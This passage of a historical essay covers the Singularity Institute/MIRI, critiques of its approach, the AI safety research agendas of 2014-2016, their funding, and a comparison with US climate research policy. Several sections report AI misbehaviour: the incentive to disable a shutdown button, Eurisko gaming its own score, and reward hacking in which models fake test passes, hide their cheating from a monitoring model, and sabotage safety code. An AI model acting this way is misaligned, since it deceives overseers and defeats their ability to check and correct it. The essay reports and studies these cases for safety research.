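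Karnofsky set out his objections fully a year later, in the May 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He announced that GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute and gave three main reasons for thinking its approach was wrong.

The first was the danger of acting on an untested theory. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an extremely powerful AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. He still thought the chance of disaster would be above 90%. The definition of safety might be wrong, for example, or the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a member of the same online forum, that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs after decades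 of practice.

This is a strong argument against switching the AI on, but a weaker one against doing the research. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but replied that the objection counted against the institute only if there was a safer alternative.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored the distinction between what he called "agent" and "tool" AI. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation but only explains the answer to its user. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a powerful tool could help people solve the problem of Friendliness before they built any agents.

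Karnofsky considered the reply that some people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He argued that such people would not use a theory of Friendliness either, because it would slow them down, and that the right response would be security measures to stop anyone from launching an unsafe agent. This argument is close to Hibbard's view that a theory cannot restrain people who do not want to use it, and it points towards policy more than research. But Karnofsky did not say what the measures would be or who would enforce them.

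Yudkowsky replied to this objection in June. He argued that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but is hard to turn into safe mathematics. Suppose someone asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of their disease, and it answers that they will certainly die soon. If they kill themselves in despair, the disease is gone at no cost, and a badly chosen measure would count the answer as a success. Users also cannot check advice they do not understand, such as a claim that a certain DNA sequence will produce a cure for cancer. Designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent, and the institute wanted to train people in it.

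Muehlhauser also denied that the institute had been negligent. He pointed out that AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen tools as the obvious answer, and that much software already acts without asking anyone, including the programs that trade shares and control car engines. He added that companies would have strong economic reasons to turn tools into agents. He was right, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. Karnofsky's distinction was still worth making, and the institute would have been more persuasive if it had discussed the distinction before a critic did.

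The third objection was that the institute was preparing for too specific a future. Its theory would matter only if general AI arrived in a sudden jump, before more limited systems had changed the world, and if making an AI intelligent was separate from making it good. Karnofsky noted that programmers judged Siri's intelligence by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

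Muehlhauser answered in July that the case did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not automatically do what people wanted, and that research begun now could improve the odds of a good outcome. Some of that research would be about coordination between AI developers. This broader case is easier to accept, but it makes it harder for donors to tell which work their money would support.

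Karnofsky's figures imply that the institute had roughly a 1% chance of success at best, though he did not multiply them himself. He gave less than a 10% chance that the theory would matter, and less than a 10% chance that an AI built on it would turn out well. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", a name for arguments in which a large enough prize is supposed to justify any gamble, and the institute's staff had told him in 2011 that they rejected it too. A comment on GiveWell's blog made a related complaint that arguments for reducing the risk of extinction seemed to sound equally good regardless of what was proposed or who would carry it out.

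### Doubts about the team

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute could carry out any plan this difficult. In 2011 he had asked for achievements that an outsider could recognize, such as patents, publications or a commercial product, and suggested speech recognition or translation software. The staff worried that knowledge useful for building AI in general might help someone build an unFriendly AI first, so some of the most convincing evidence of their ability would have been work they thought dangerous to release. Karnofsky was not persuaded, because he thought they could find harmless applications.

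By May 2012 Karnofsky had a longer list of concerns. He thought the institute had argued its case badly and had few impressive endorsements. Thiel gave it money, but Karnofsky had seen no public statement from him agreeing with its specific views. It seemed to Karnofsky that the institute's staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational, and he saw little evidence that they were. He also complained that they spent most of their time on activities such as blog posts and rationality training rather than on AI or the theory of Friendliness.

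The institute had reported losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky thought a loss of this size in such a small organization showed a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

Academics also had doubts, according to the reader who sent Muehlhauser the question *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, in November 2011. The reader wrote that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. This was an impression, not a survey result, but if it was roughly true, the plan to attract professors on sabbatical had little chance.

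Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He had read a draft of the critique and commented that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Before September 2011, he wrote, the institute had no strategic plan or list of its research problems, and it hardly managed its staff. When he began as an intern that April, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. He had since fixed many of the problems by following standard advice from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits.

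Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether money had been the obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements had required more funding than in previous years. Muehlhauser replied that many of them had cost very little. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organization himself, and that donations had kept it going until it found someone who could.

Muehlhauser gave a different explanation for the time spent on blogs and conferences. He said a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a movement before it could get either. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the February 2011 interview. If a shortage of money was partly what held back the research, GiveWell's question was an excellent opportunity to say so.

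### Whether a better proposal would have helped

In February 2011 the lack of a proposal settled the question of whether GiveWell should recommend the institute to new donors. But a good proposal probably would not have led to a recommendation that year, because GiveWell had not yet opened its evaluations to every kind of charity and Karnofsky already doubted the work and the team.

By May 2012 the institute had a strategic plan, but Karnofsky's verdict was harsher. He now thought that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies to his objections, and said that impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his mind. He did not mention a detailed budget as something that might. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* shows that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell,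 has since become one of the institute's largest donors, but Karnofsky changed his mind because of later developments.

People who already shared the institute's concerns were easier to convince. Contributions rose by about half in 2012, from $664,211 to $1,006,055, despite the critique. The new plans may have helped, as may better management and fundraising, but the accounts don't show how much each one mattered.

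The best argument for blaming the lack of proposals is that it had also made the team harder to trust. Karnofsky complained that the strategic plan's goals were either trivial, like designing a new website, or vague, like publishing more papers. A fundable proposal commits an organization to a result that outsiders can check. If the institute had made a few modest promises of this kind in 2005 and kept them, it would have had a track record to show him by 2011. It still might not have persuaded him that its theory was right, since finishing papers on time could not show that a Friendly AI would work.

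## The view that a technical framework was missing, and the agendas of 2014 to 2016

In early 2014 GiveWell, the charity evaluator that had turned down the Singularity Institute two years before, interviewed several established AI researchers about how their field might affect society. One was Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He thought the risks of advanced AI needed immediate attention, and that research was lacking because AI researchers had no technical framework in which to do it.

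### Russell, Mitchell and Dietterich

GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a summary of the interview, calls the lack of a technical framework the "key obstacle" to progress. By a framework, Russell seems to have meant a rigorous way of stating the questions, so that one researcher could work on them and another could check the results. He suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two at a retreat to create one. Publishing the framework and getting some useful technical results would then take a few years. After that, government agencies such as DARPA, which pays for military research, or the National Science Foundation (NSF) might fund a full research programme. He thought neither agency was likely to provide money sooner.

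The retreat had a purpose, a size and a length, and lacked only a price and a list of names to be a fundable proposal.

Russell also mentioned obstacles that a framework would not remove. AI researchers associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials. Some took any warning as an attack on their field, and most were busy with more immediate problems. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of his colleagues were not interested in the long-term effects of AI. If he was right about them, few would have used a framework published in 1998. His argument explains why researchers who were already worried did so little, but not why so few were worried.

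In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, gave no sign that he was waiting for a technical framework. He said that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and he considered computer viruses and the trade-offs between privacy and data sharing more serious. Criminals have reasons to write better viruses, he pointed out, but researchers have few reasons to build an AI that threatens society. He could imagine an accident in the very long run, if a system became too sophisticated for people to understand and had some motive to hide what it was doing. He thought it made sense for researchers to consider such questions "at least a little bit".

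Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University came closer to Russell's view. He doubted that an AI could improve itself in a runaway chain reaction, partly because learning systems ran out of memory. One he had worked on for DARPA filled its disks in about a week. But in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he said that AI researchers already accepted safety as a legitimate subject, and that funding agencies were less interested in it than in making AI more capable. He expected research grants to attract more academics, though he warned that their proposals might be hard to evaluate.

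Dietterich's warning partly supports Russell's view, since reviewers without a framework have little basis for judging a proposal. But Russell expected a framework to bring in government money, while Dietterich expected money to bring in the researchers, who could then presumably work out a framework.

Three interviews cannot establish what thousands of AI researchers thought. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) provides some further evidence for Russell's side. MIRI had heard that AI researchers were starting to accept that the problem was important and to ask, "What could my students and I do about it?" This evidence is second-hand, and MIRI had an obvious interest in believing it. It is also not independent of Russell, because MIRI cited his conversations at AI conferences as one reason for the new interest.

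### MIRI's turn to mathematics

By then MIRI had spent more than a year trying to produce something that such people could work on. In April 2013, after consulting more than 20 outside advisers, it announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). One reason was that research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige than MIRI, were starting to do more outreach.

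The other reason was that mathematicians can enjoy a clear problem without believing that it matters to the world. MIRI classed an open question about Friendly AI as mathematics if somebody could state it clearly, and as philosophy otherwise. Working out what humanity would want, the central task of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was still philosophy. Few academics took up MIRI's research on strategy, such as how AI might develop, because it depended on assumptions they did not share. But when MIRI posted a draft mathematical result on its blog, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

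MIRI's main example was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI will change its own code only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version, likewise, takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. To approve the new version, the old one must prove that whatever the new one proves is true. Both use the same system of logic, so the old version must prove, for any statement P, that if its own system proves P, then P is true.

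In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. So the AI cannot trust its successor's proofs in general. It would have to find each proof itself first, which defeats the purpose of building a more intelligent successor. Logicians can start work on this problem immediately, although it is idealized, since no real AI works entirely by proof.

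The new strategy was also cheap. MIRI expected a workshop for four to eight mathematicians to cost about $5,000. This was a far more precise request than the ones that had frustrated Karnofsky. In 2013 MIRI produced roughly as much public research on Friendly AI as in all earlier years combined, according to its *2013 in Review*.

However, this kind of interest is weak evidence of uptake, because a mathematician can comment on a theorem without adopting the concern behind it. MIRI also learned from the workshops that newcomers struggled to contribute without better tutorials and more time to think. So in June 2014 it planned to publish an overview of the research and set a "stretch" goal of raising $1.7 million that year.

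### MIRI's agenda, December 2014

On 23 December 2014, MIRI released *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), an overview of its technical research agenda (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to give it good goals, and how to make it help its programmers correct their mistakes. They wrote mainly for technical readers and set off most of the open questions under the label "Technical problem", each with a reference to a longer discussion.

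One group of problems concerns logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how the machine works also knows which chute the ball will come out of. In practice, a person could know how every part works and still be unsure, because working through the steps would take too long. Mathematicians are in the same position when they think that an unproved statement is probably true.

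The task is to find a good rule for assigning probabilities in such cases. A researcher could list the properties the rule should have, and then try to prove either that some computer program has them all or that none can. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote, one group had defined an attractive set of probabilities, and two other researchers had proved that no program could even approximate it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI found a method with many of the desired properties, but it was much too slow to use.

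The shutdown problem can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a job, and its operators have a button that stops it. If the AI gets 0 points for stopping, it gains by disabling the button, and if it gets 15, it gains by pressing the button. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, suggested giving the AI exactly as many points for stopping as it would otherwise expect to earn, in this case 10, so that it gains nothing by interfering. Soares and Fallenstein called this a partial solution. One difficulty is that an AI that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair it.

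*Creating Friendly AI* had tried to solve the same problem in 2001 by making the AI uncertain about its goals. Soares and Fallenstein did not think that was enough, because such an AI could still resist changes to the system that handled its uncertainty. Yudkowsky had intended causal validity semantics, the deepest layer of his design, to deal with this, but thirteen years later his organization listed the problem as unsolved.

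The agenda also contains a new version of Yudkowsky's objection to Bill Hibbard. An AI that learns human values from examples of happy and suffering people might conclude that people value human-shaped things that act happy, and build simple animatronic figures. Yudkowsky made the objection in 2003 to argue against a draft law. The 2014 agenda treats it as an open problem called ambiguity identification: how can a program find what its examples leave unclear and ask its operators about it? Here, the examples do not show whether the happy figures have to be real people. This question is much more useful to researchers than the original dispute because they could study it with simple data, such as pictures of cats.

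Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could work on immediately, that few others were studying, and whose solutions would help with safety more than with AI in general. They left out methods for proving ordinary software correct, for example, because many researchers already worked on them. They also avoided problems that could safely be left to a future AI, such as computer vision, which an AI would have its own incentive to improve. A deceptive AI, however, could not be relied on to work out how to make AIs honest.

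A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought the two had to develop together. Soares and Fallenstein had anticipated this objection with an example from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching a tree of every possible move. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea to design and judge their shortcuts. The example is a good argument for theory, but the reader's doubt was reasonable, because Shannon knew the rules of chess, while nobody in 2014 knew what kind of program would be generally intelligent.

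The agenda suited people who liked logic and decision theory, but it was less useful to the much larger number who trained neural networks, because most of it required proofs rather than experiments.

### The open letter and its research priorities, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 by Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others, invited a much wider group, including AI researchers, lawyers and economists, to a private conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Tallinn paid for it, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. The conference was larger than the retreat Russell had imagined and covered more than technical questions, but it also produced a list of problems.

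FLI published an open letter in support of this research on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then. They included Russell, Dietterich, Yudkowsky and all three co-founders of Google DeepMind. The letter later gathered more than 8,000 signatures. It mentions "concrete research directions that can be pursued today" but makes no demand of any government.

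Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research directions in a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It surveys many fields rather than offering a single framework. It divides the work for computer scientists into verification, validity, security and control, most of which were already familiar to engineers.

Verification means proving that a system will meet its formal requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. Programmers had already proved a complete operating-system kernel correct in this way. An AI is harder to verify because its designers only partly know the environment it will act in, and because the AI changes as it learns. One starting point was to prove that the AI acts correctly given the information it has, without having to describe the whole world.

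Validity is about whether the requirements were the right ones. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. In a room with 10 grams of dirt, the robot could collect 10 grams and stop. But if it keeps emptying its container onto the floor and starting again, it collects 20 grams in two rounds and 200 in twenty. It satisfies its requirement better each time, but the floor gets no cleaner. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can reveal this mistake, because "desirable" has no formal definition.

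Russell and colleagues included the difficulty of verifying a system that modifies itself among the longer-term problems. This is essentially the Löbian obstacle, MIRI's most unusual subject. Leading AI researchers had now endorsed a list that included it, though it was a small part of that list.

The document also has sections on economics and law. Russell and colleagues asked which policies were worth studying and how to judge them. They suggested criteria such as whether a government could enforce a policy and whether anyone would adopt it, which are similar to Kingdon's tests for whether a proposal survives. They recommended no policy for AI in general, but wrote a research agenda for people who might one day write policy proposals.

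They argued for long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. Mitchell could have accepted this argument without changing his estimate of the danger, and so could anyone who thought advanced AI was unlikely but possible. It was much easier to accept than Yudkowsky's argument, which may explain the number of signatures better than the technical problems do.

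### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June 2016

In 2011 Dario Amodei told Tallinn that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to be useful. Five years later he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda that did not use them. Amodei and his five colleagues worked on machine learning at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote for others in the field. One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, had taken part in GiveWell's interviews with Russell and Mitchell.

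"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that extreme scenarios about superintelligence led to imprecise speculation and were not needed to discuss accidents. It used the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot might break things, cheat on its measure of success, or behave badly when its owners could not check its work. It might also try a dangerous experiment, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or fail when moved to a factory.

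Consider the problem of side effects. A robot that gets a reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase if the vase is in its way. Its designers could subtract points for broken vases, but they cannot list everything that it might damage. Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment, and worked through several versions:

- **Compare the room with how it was at the start.** The robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. If somebody put a coffee cup on a desk, it would have a reason to take the cup away.
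- **Compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing.** The cup can then stay. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box, since letting go would hardly be harmless.
- **Compare the room with the result of a method already known to be safe.** The robot could start from that method and look for improvements.

They also described an experiment that a graduate student could have begun within a week. The student would build a simple simulated room in which a program has to move a block past many vases, rearrange the vases for every trial, and see whether the program learns to avoid them without being told to.

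Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when good feedback is hard to provide often. Nobody has time to inspect an office for hours after every practice run, so a cleaning robot has to learn mostly from signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this by hiding the reward on all but a few trials. For instance, a program might have to learn an Atari game while seeing its true score only a handful of times. A new method succeeds if it learns faster than a program that ignores the unscored trials, and ideally almost as fast as one that sees every score.

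Neither of the earlier agendas offered people in machine learning a task like this, with a baseline, a measure and a familiar set of games. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to the framework that Russell wanted, although it is a collection of problems with a common vocabulary. Solving those problems might not be enough. A method that protects vases from a clumsy robot may fail with an AI that understands the method and looks for exceptions. Amodei and colleagues expected the basic difficulties to become more important as AI advanced, but they could not show that the solutions would keep working.

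### Reward gaming in 2001 and 2016

Some of these problems were old. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky discussed "wireheading", in which an AI interferes with its own measure of success. His main example came from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored them by how much they had contributed. One rule quickly reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture. Lenat stopped this by putting some of the code where the rules could not change it.

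Yudkowsky thought that locking up the code would work only for a while. In the longer term, he thought a sufficiently intelligent AI would not want to cheat, because it would judge possible futures by its present goals. If it foresaw itself full of artificial pleasure and doing nothing useful, it would think "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!" Until the AI could predict the effects of changing its goal system, he thought its programmers should teach it to avoid all such changes.

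Amodei and colleagues called the problem "reward hacking" and defined it more broadly. They gave six general causes and ten possible remedies. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one judged by how much bleach it uses might pour bleach down the drain.

| | *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | A future AI that understands its own goals | Programs that learn from rewards, which researchers already had |
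| What goes wrong | The AI tampers with its goals or its measure of success | The same, and also exploiting a poor measure without any tampering |
| Main remedies | Forbid tampering at first; later the AI sees for itself that it is a mistake | Ten partial remedies, such as combining several rewards or setting traps to detect cheating |
| How to test them | No experiment | Put a program in a simulated world where it can fool its own senses, and see whether it does |

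The ideas overlap more than the difference in style suggests. One of the ten remedies is to reward a program for the future it plans instead of the present it observes. The program would then lose points for planning to replace its reward, before the replacement could take effect. This is close to Yudkowsky's "Uh oh". Another remedy, isolating the program from its reward signal, resembles Lenat's. The traps are the "tripwires" Tallinn had asked for in 2011, when Karnofsky thought it was too early to design them.

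Yudkowsky's answer works only if the AI has goals separate from its measure of success. A program that learns from rewards may have no such goals, because its training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed the literature between the two works and concluded in 2013 that the problem was still unsolved for advanced self-improving machines, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to cheat.

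Researchers in 2001 therefore had a description of the problem, a real example and a proposed solution, but no way to find out whether the solution worked. This supports Russell's argument, but better writing could have supplied only part of what was missing, because the experiments of 2016 also depended on learning programs and simulated worlds that had improved a great deal since 2001.

### Whether the money or the agenda came first

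Elon Musk, who had signed the open letter and attended the conference, gave FLI $10 million for research grants. CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January, four days after the letter, and said that most of the money would go to technical research. The gift was about ten times what the Singularity Institute received in contributions in 2012.

FLI then invited proposals. On 1 July it announced grants totalling about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Russell, Dietterich and MIRI's Benja Fallenstein led winning projects. Tegmark told Carrier Management (2015), a trade magazine, that all earlier investment had gone into making AI more intelligent and none into managing it. MIRI's donors had already funded work on managing AI, but had given far less than FLI was now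 granting.

FLI had planned to spend $6 million of Musk's gift in this round. The rest came from Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000, its first large grant for AI safety. According to its page about the grant, its staff and Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, reviewed the first applications and found more good ones than FLI could afford.

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start a centre for AI safety research under Russell at Berkeley. It also gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about the technical research its reviewers had read.

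| Money | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Musk to FLI, $10 million | January 2015 | Four days after the open letter |
| Open Philanthropy to FLI, $1,186,000 | Mid-2015 | About five months after the open letter |
| FLI to Fallenstein at MIRI | July 2015 | Six months after MIRI's agenda |
| Open Philanthropy to Berkeley and MIRI, about $6.1 million | August 2016 | After all three agendas |

Every sum came after at least one agenda, as one would expect from Russell's argument. But Musk's stated reason was that leading AI researchers had said safety was important, and he did not mention any particular problem on their list. The agenda may have mattered mostly because it gave respected people something specific to sign. Four days is also a very short time to be persuaded, and Musk was already an adviser to CSER, so he was probably worried before he read the letter.

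The grants also came well before there was anything Russell would have called a framework. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to know which lines of research would be relevant, and was glad to support a wide range. Some applicants told its staff they were not sure what kinds of work were eligible. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds, perhaps because the grants were small. The winning projects included little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. The priorities had reached many academics, but not all of them had a clear idea of what to do.

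*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by contrast, came almost a year after the FLI grants. Amodei had spent part of 2015 reading applications, and one of his co-authors, Paul Christiano, led a project that FLI had funded. Both were already interested, so it would be too much to say that the money caused the agenda. Still, this is roughly what Dietterich had expected when he said that grants would attract researchers.

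Russell's prediction was about government agencies, so private donors did not refute it by moving faster. The NSF did not open a programme on the safety of learning systems until 2023, and Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. By then researchers had published many technical results. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had said the FLI grant carried a risk that more attention to AI safety could lead to counterproductive regulation, although it expected the grant to make this less likely on balance.

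### What researchers did with the lists

Researchers turned several of the problems into standard tests. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), programs move around small simulated worlds that include tasks on side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration. Two ordinary learning programs became good at earning the reward they could see, but failed the tasks in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a "landmark paper" and reported some progress on side effects from a method that treats the stated reward as incomplete.

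Reward hacking has since become a practical problem for AI companies. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) described a model that OpenAI was training to write software, which learned to pass tests without doing the work, for example by making a program quit before the tests had run. A second model could often detect this by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalized the first model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a capable program might recognize a trap and avoid it.

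In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other situations, and sometimes tried to sabotage code for safety research.

MIRI's mathematical problems attracted fewer people. In 2016 MIRI published a second agenda, on eight areas of machine learning, many of which already interested other researchers in that field (Taylor et al., 2016). MIRI changed direction again in 2024, when it said in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it planned to concentrate on policy and public outreach.

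## Does a research agenda count as a solution?

The argument that a research agenda counts as a solution can start from Kingdon's broad definition of a policy entrepreneur, under which promoting "the prominence of ideas" is enough. DeLeo and colleagues also describe the policy stream broadly, as containing ideas and only "in some cases" policy solutions.

Under these descriptions, Yudkowsky could count as an entrepreneur, but his writings still would not count as a solution. Scholars have since given people who promote a problem a separate name. In *From policy theory to application*, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis use the term "problem broker" for someone who presents a condition as a public problem and works to make policymakers accept that view. The institute fit this role only partly at most, because it described a danger but addressed donors and programmers instead of officials. In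 2011, Jaan Tallinn said its most important contribution was pointing out the problem, which is closer to a problem broker's role than to supplying a solution.

A better argument for counting research as a solution is that governments and donors can fund it, and activists often campaign for such funding. In 2001, Friendly AI was what *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) calls "undone science", meaning research that nobody has funded or finished but that social movements consider worth doing.

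Congress has also responded to worries about new technology with research programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a 2003 law set up programmes and started research on issues that included the health and safety risks of nanotechnology. The law, now part of the U.S. Code (2018), also requires officials to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Superhuman AI therefore appeared in a federal research statute two years after *Creating Friendly AI*, though only as one of several social concerns about nanotechnology.

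### The climate programme of 1990

The US Global Change Research Program is the best-documented case of a government responding to a large, uncertain risk by paying for research. Its history, as told in the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), closely follows Kingdon's sequence. In 1983 NASA set up a committee on which scientists and agency officials negotiated a common list of research priorities. In 1987 Senator Joe Biden introduced a bill calling for a national programme to study climate change. After the heat waves, drought and testimony of the NASA scientist James Hansen in the summer of 1988, politicians suddenly needed to do something visible. An interagency committee had a research plan ready in 1989, and Congress wrote the programme into law the following year.

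The text of the law, which appears in the National Research Council's *Global Environmental Change* (1999), shows how a list of open questions can become a policy. Congress named fourteen agencies and offices to a coordinating committee. The committee had a year to produce a ten-year research plan, with an estimate of the federal money it would need, and had to revise the plan at least every three years. It also had to give Congress an assessment of the findings at least every four years. Each agency had to state how much of its budget request would go to each part of the programme. Scientists still had to choose the questions and answer them, but officials who liked the idea had a specific proposal they could vote for.

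The programme's budget passed $1 billion in 1991 and reached $1.8 billion in 1995, although much of this was relabelled existing funding and more than half went to NASA's satellites. By 2023 the budget was about $4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025).

Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote his doctoral thesis on the programme, and Daniel Sarewitz saw this success as the problem. Their 2003 essay *Wanted*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the country had spent more than $20 billion over 13 years while the politics of climate change became more intractable. "For politicians, research itself served as action," they wrote. Supporters and opponents of emissions cuts had both backed the programme, each expecting the science to help their side, and both were right. Pielke repeated the point in *Trump Comes for Climate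 Research* (2025), in his newsletter The Honest Broker. He recalled that Democrats had hoped the programme would stimulate political action, Republicans had wanted it as a substitute for action, and scientists had wanted the funding.

Congress seems to have seen the danger, because it added a clause barring anyone from using the law to prevent or delay federal action against climate change or ozone depletion. The clause could stop lawyers from citing the programme as a reason to wait, but politicians could still do so. A White House memorandum from the same period, released by accident, proposed responding to public concern by raising "the many uncertainties".

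The programme also struggled to produce what the law required. In *Usable information for policy* (1995), Pielke found that in 1994 the White House replaced the committee in charge, partly because the committee had failed to give policymakers usable information.

The research gave politicians an excuse for doing nothing, but it is harder to say how much it delayed action. Officials had other options, since a 1991 report by the National Academy of Sciences listed 58 policies for limiting warming. The Clinton administration's proposed energy tax passed the House but failed in the Senate under pressure from industry. In 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 to reject any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. Opposition this strong would probably have blocked most measures even if nobody had funded the research.

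According to MSUToday's *MSU researcher part of report on US global change research program*, a National Academies review concluded that federal investment had substantially advanced knowledge of how the Earth is changing. Defenders of the programme can cite this finding, but it does not answer Pielke and Sarewitz, who agreed that the science was good but complained that it refined forecasts when policymakers needed more options. They compared this to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) working on predicting when people would die instead of on keeping them healthy. Meanwhile, spending on energy research, which might have produced cheaper alternatives to fossil fuels, had fallen by almost two-thirds since the late 1970s. So even these critics wanted the government to fund research, though not mainly the kind this programme did.

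The AI agendas look fairly good in this comparison. They were mostly about how to build safer systems, which is closer to looking for a treatment than to predicting deaths. Research also had fewer policy proposals to displace, because nobody in 2014 could have listed 58 worked-out policies for advanced AI.

But research agendas may still have substituted for policy. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes a White House committee's conclusion, from October 2016, that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The committee recommended dealing with present-day risks and investing in research. Open Philanthropy had expected its 2015 grant to make counterproductive regulation less likely, and Yudkowsky had preferred research to regulation from the start. If he was right that early laws would do harm, substitution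 was a benefit. Otherwise, the agendas may have given officials an easy way to appear to be doing something, as the climate programme did.

### What an authority can choose

The case against counting a research agenda as a solution is that a solution must be something an authority can choose, whereas a research agenda lists problems that nobody has solved yet.

Ozone is an example of what officials do when a real solution exists. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which was much easier because manufacturers had found they could profitably switch to others. Fossil fuels had no such replacement, but governments that would not regulate them could at least promise to study the climate.

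If Cairney is right that policymakers will not dwell on problems they think nobody can solve, a research agenda might even put them off. But the US government spent heavily on cancer research in the 1980s, when most solid tumours had no reliable treatment, which suggests that the lack of a solution need not deter policymakers. Everyone already agreed that cancer was terrible, however, and the climate case shows how much this matters. In 1983 a National Academy panel recommended monitoring and further study, but by one estimate the Reagan administration spent less than $50 million a year on research directly about global warming. After 1988, when the public had become worried, much the same recommendation attracted far more money, although the totals are not strictly comparable because of the relabelling.

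A research agenda can therefore work as a solution when people already accept that the problem is real. It does much less to convince people who don't, and convincing them was the institute's difficulty for most of its first decade.

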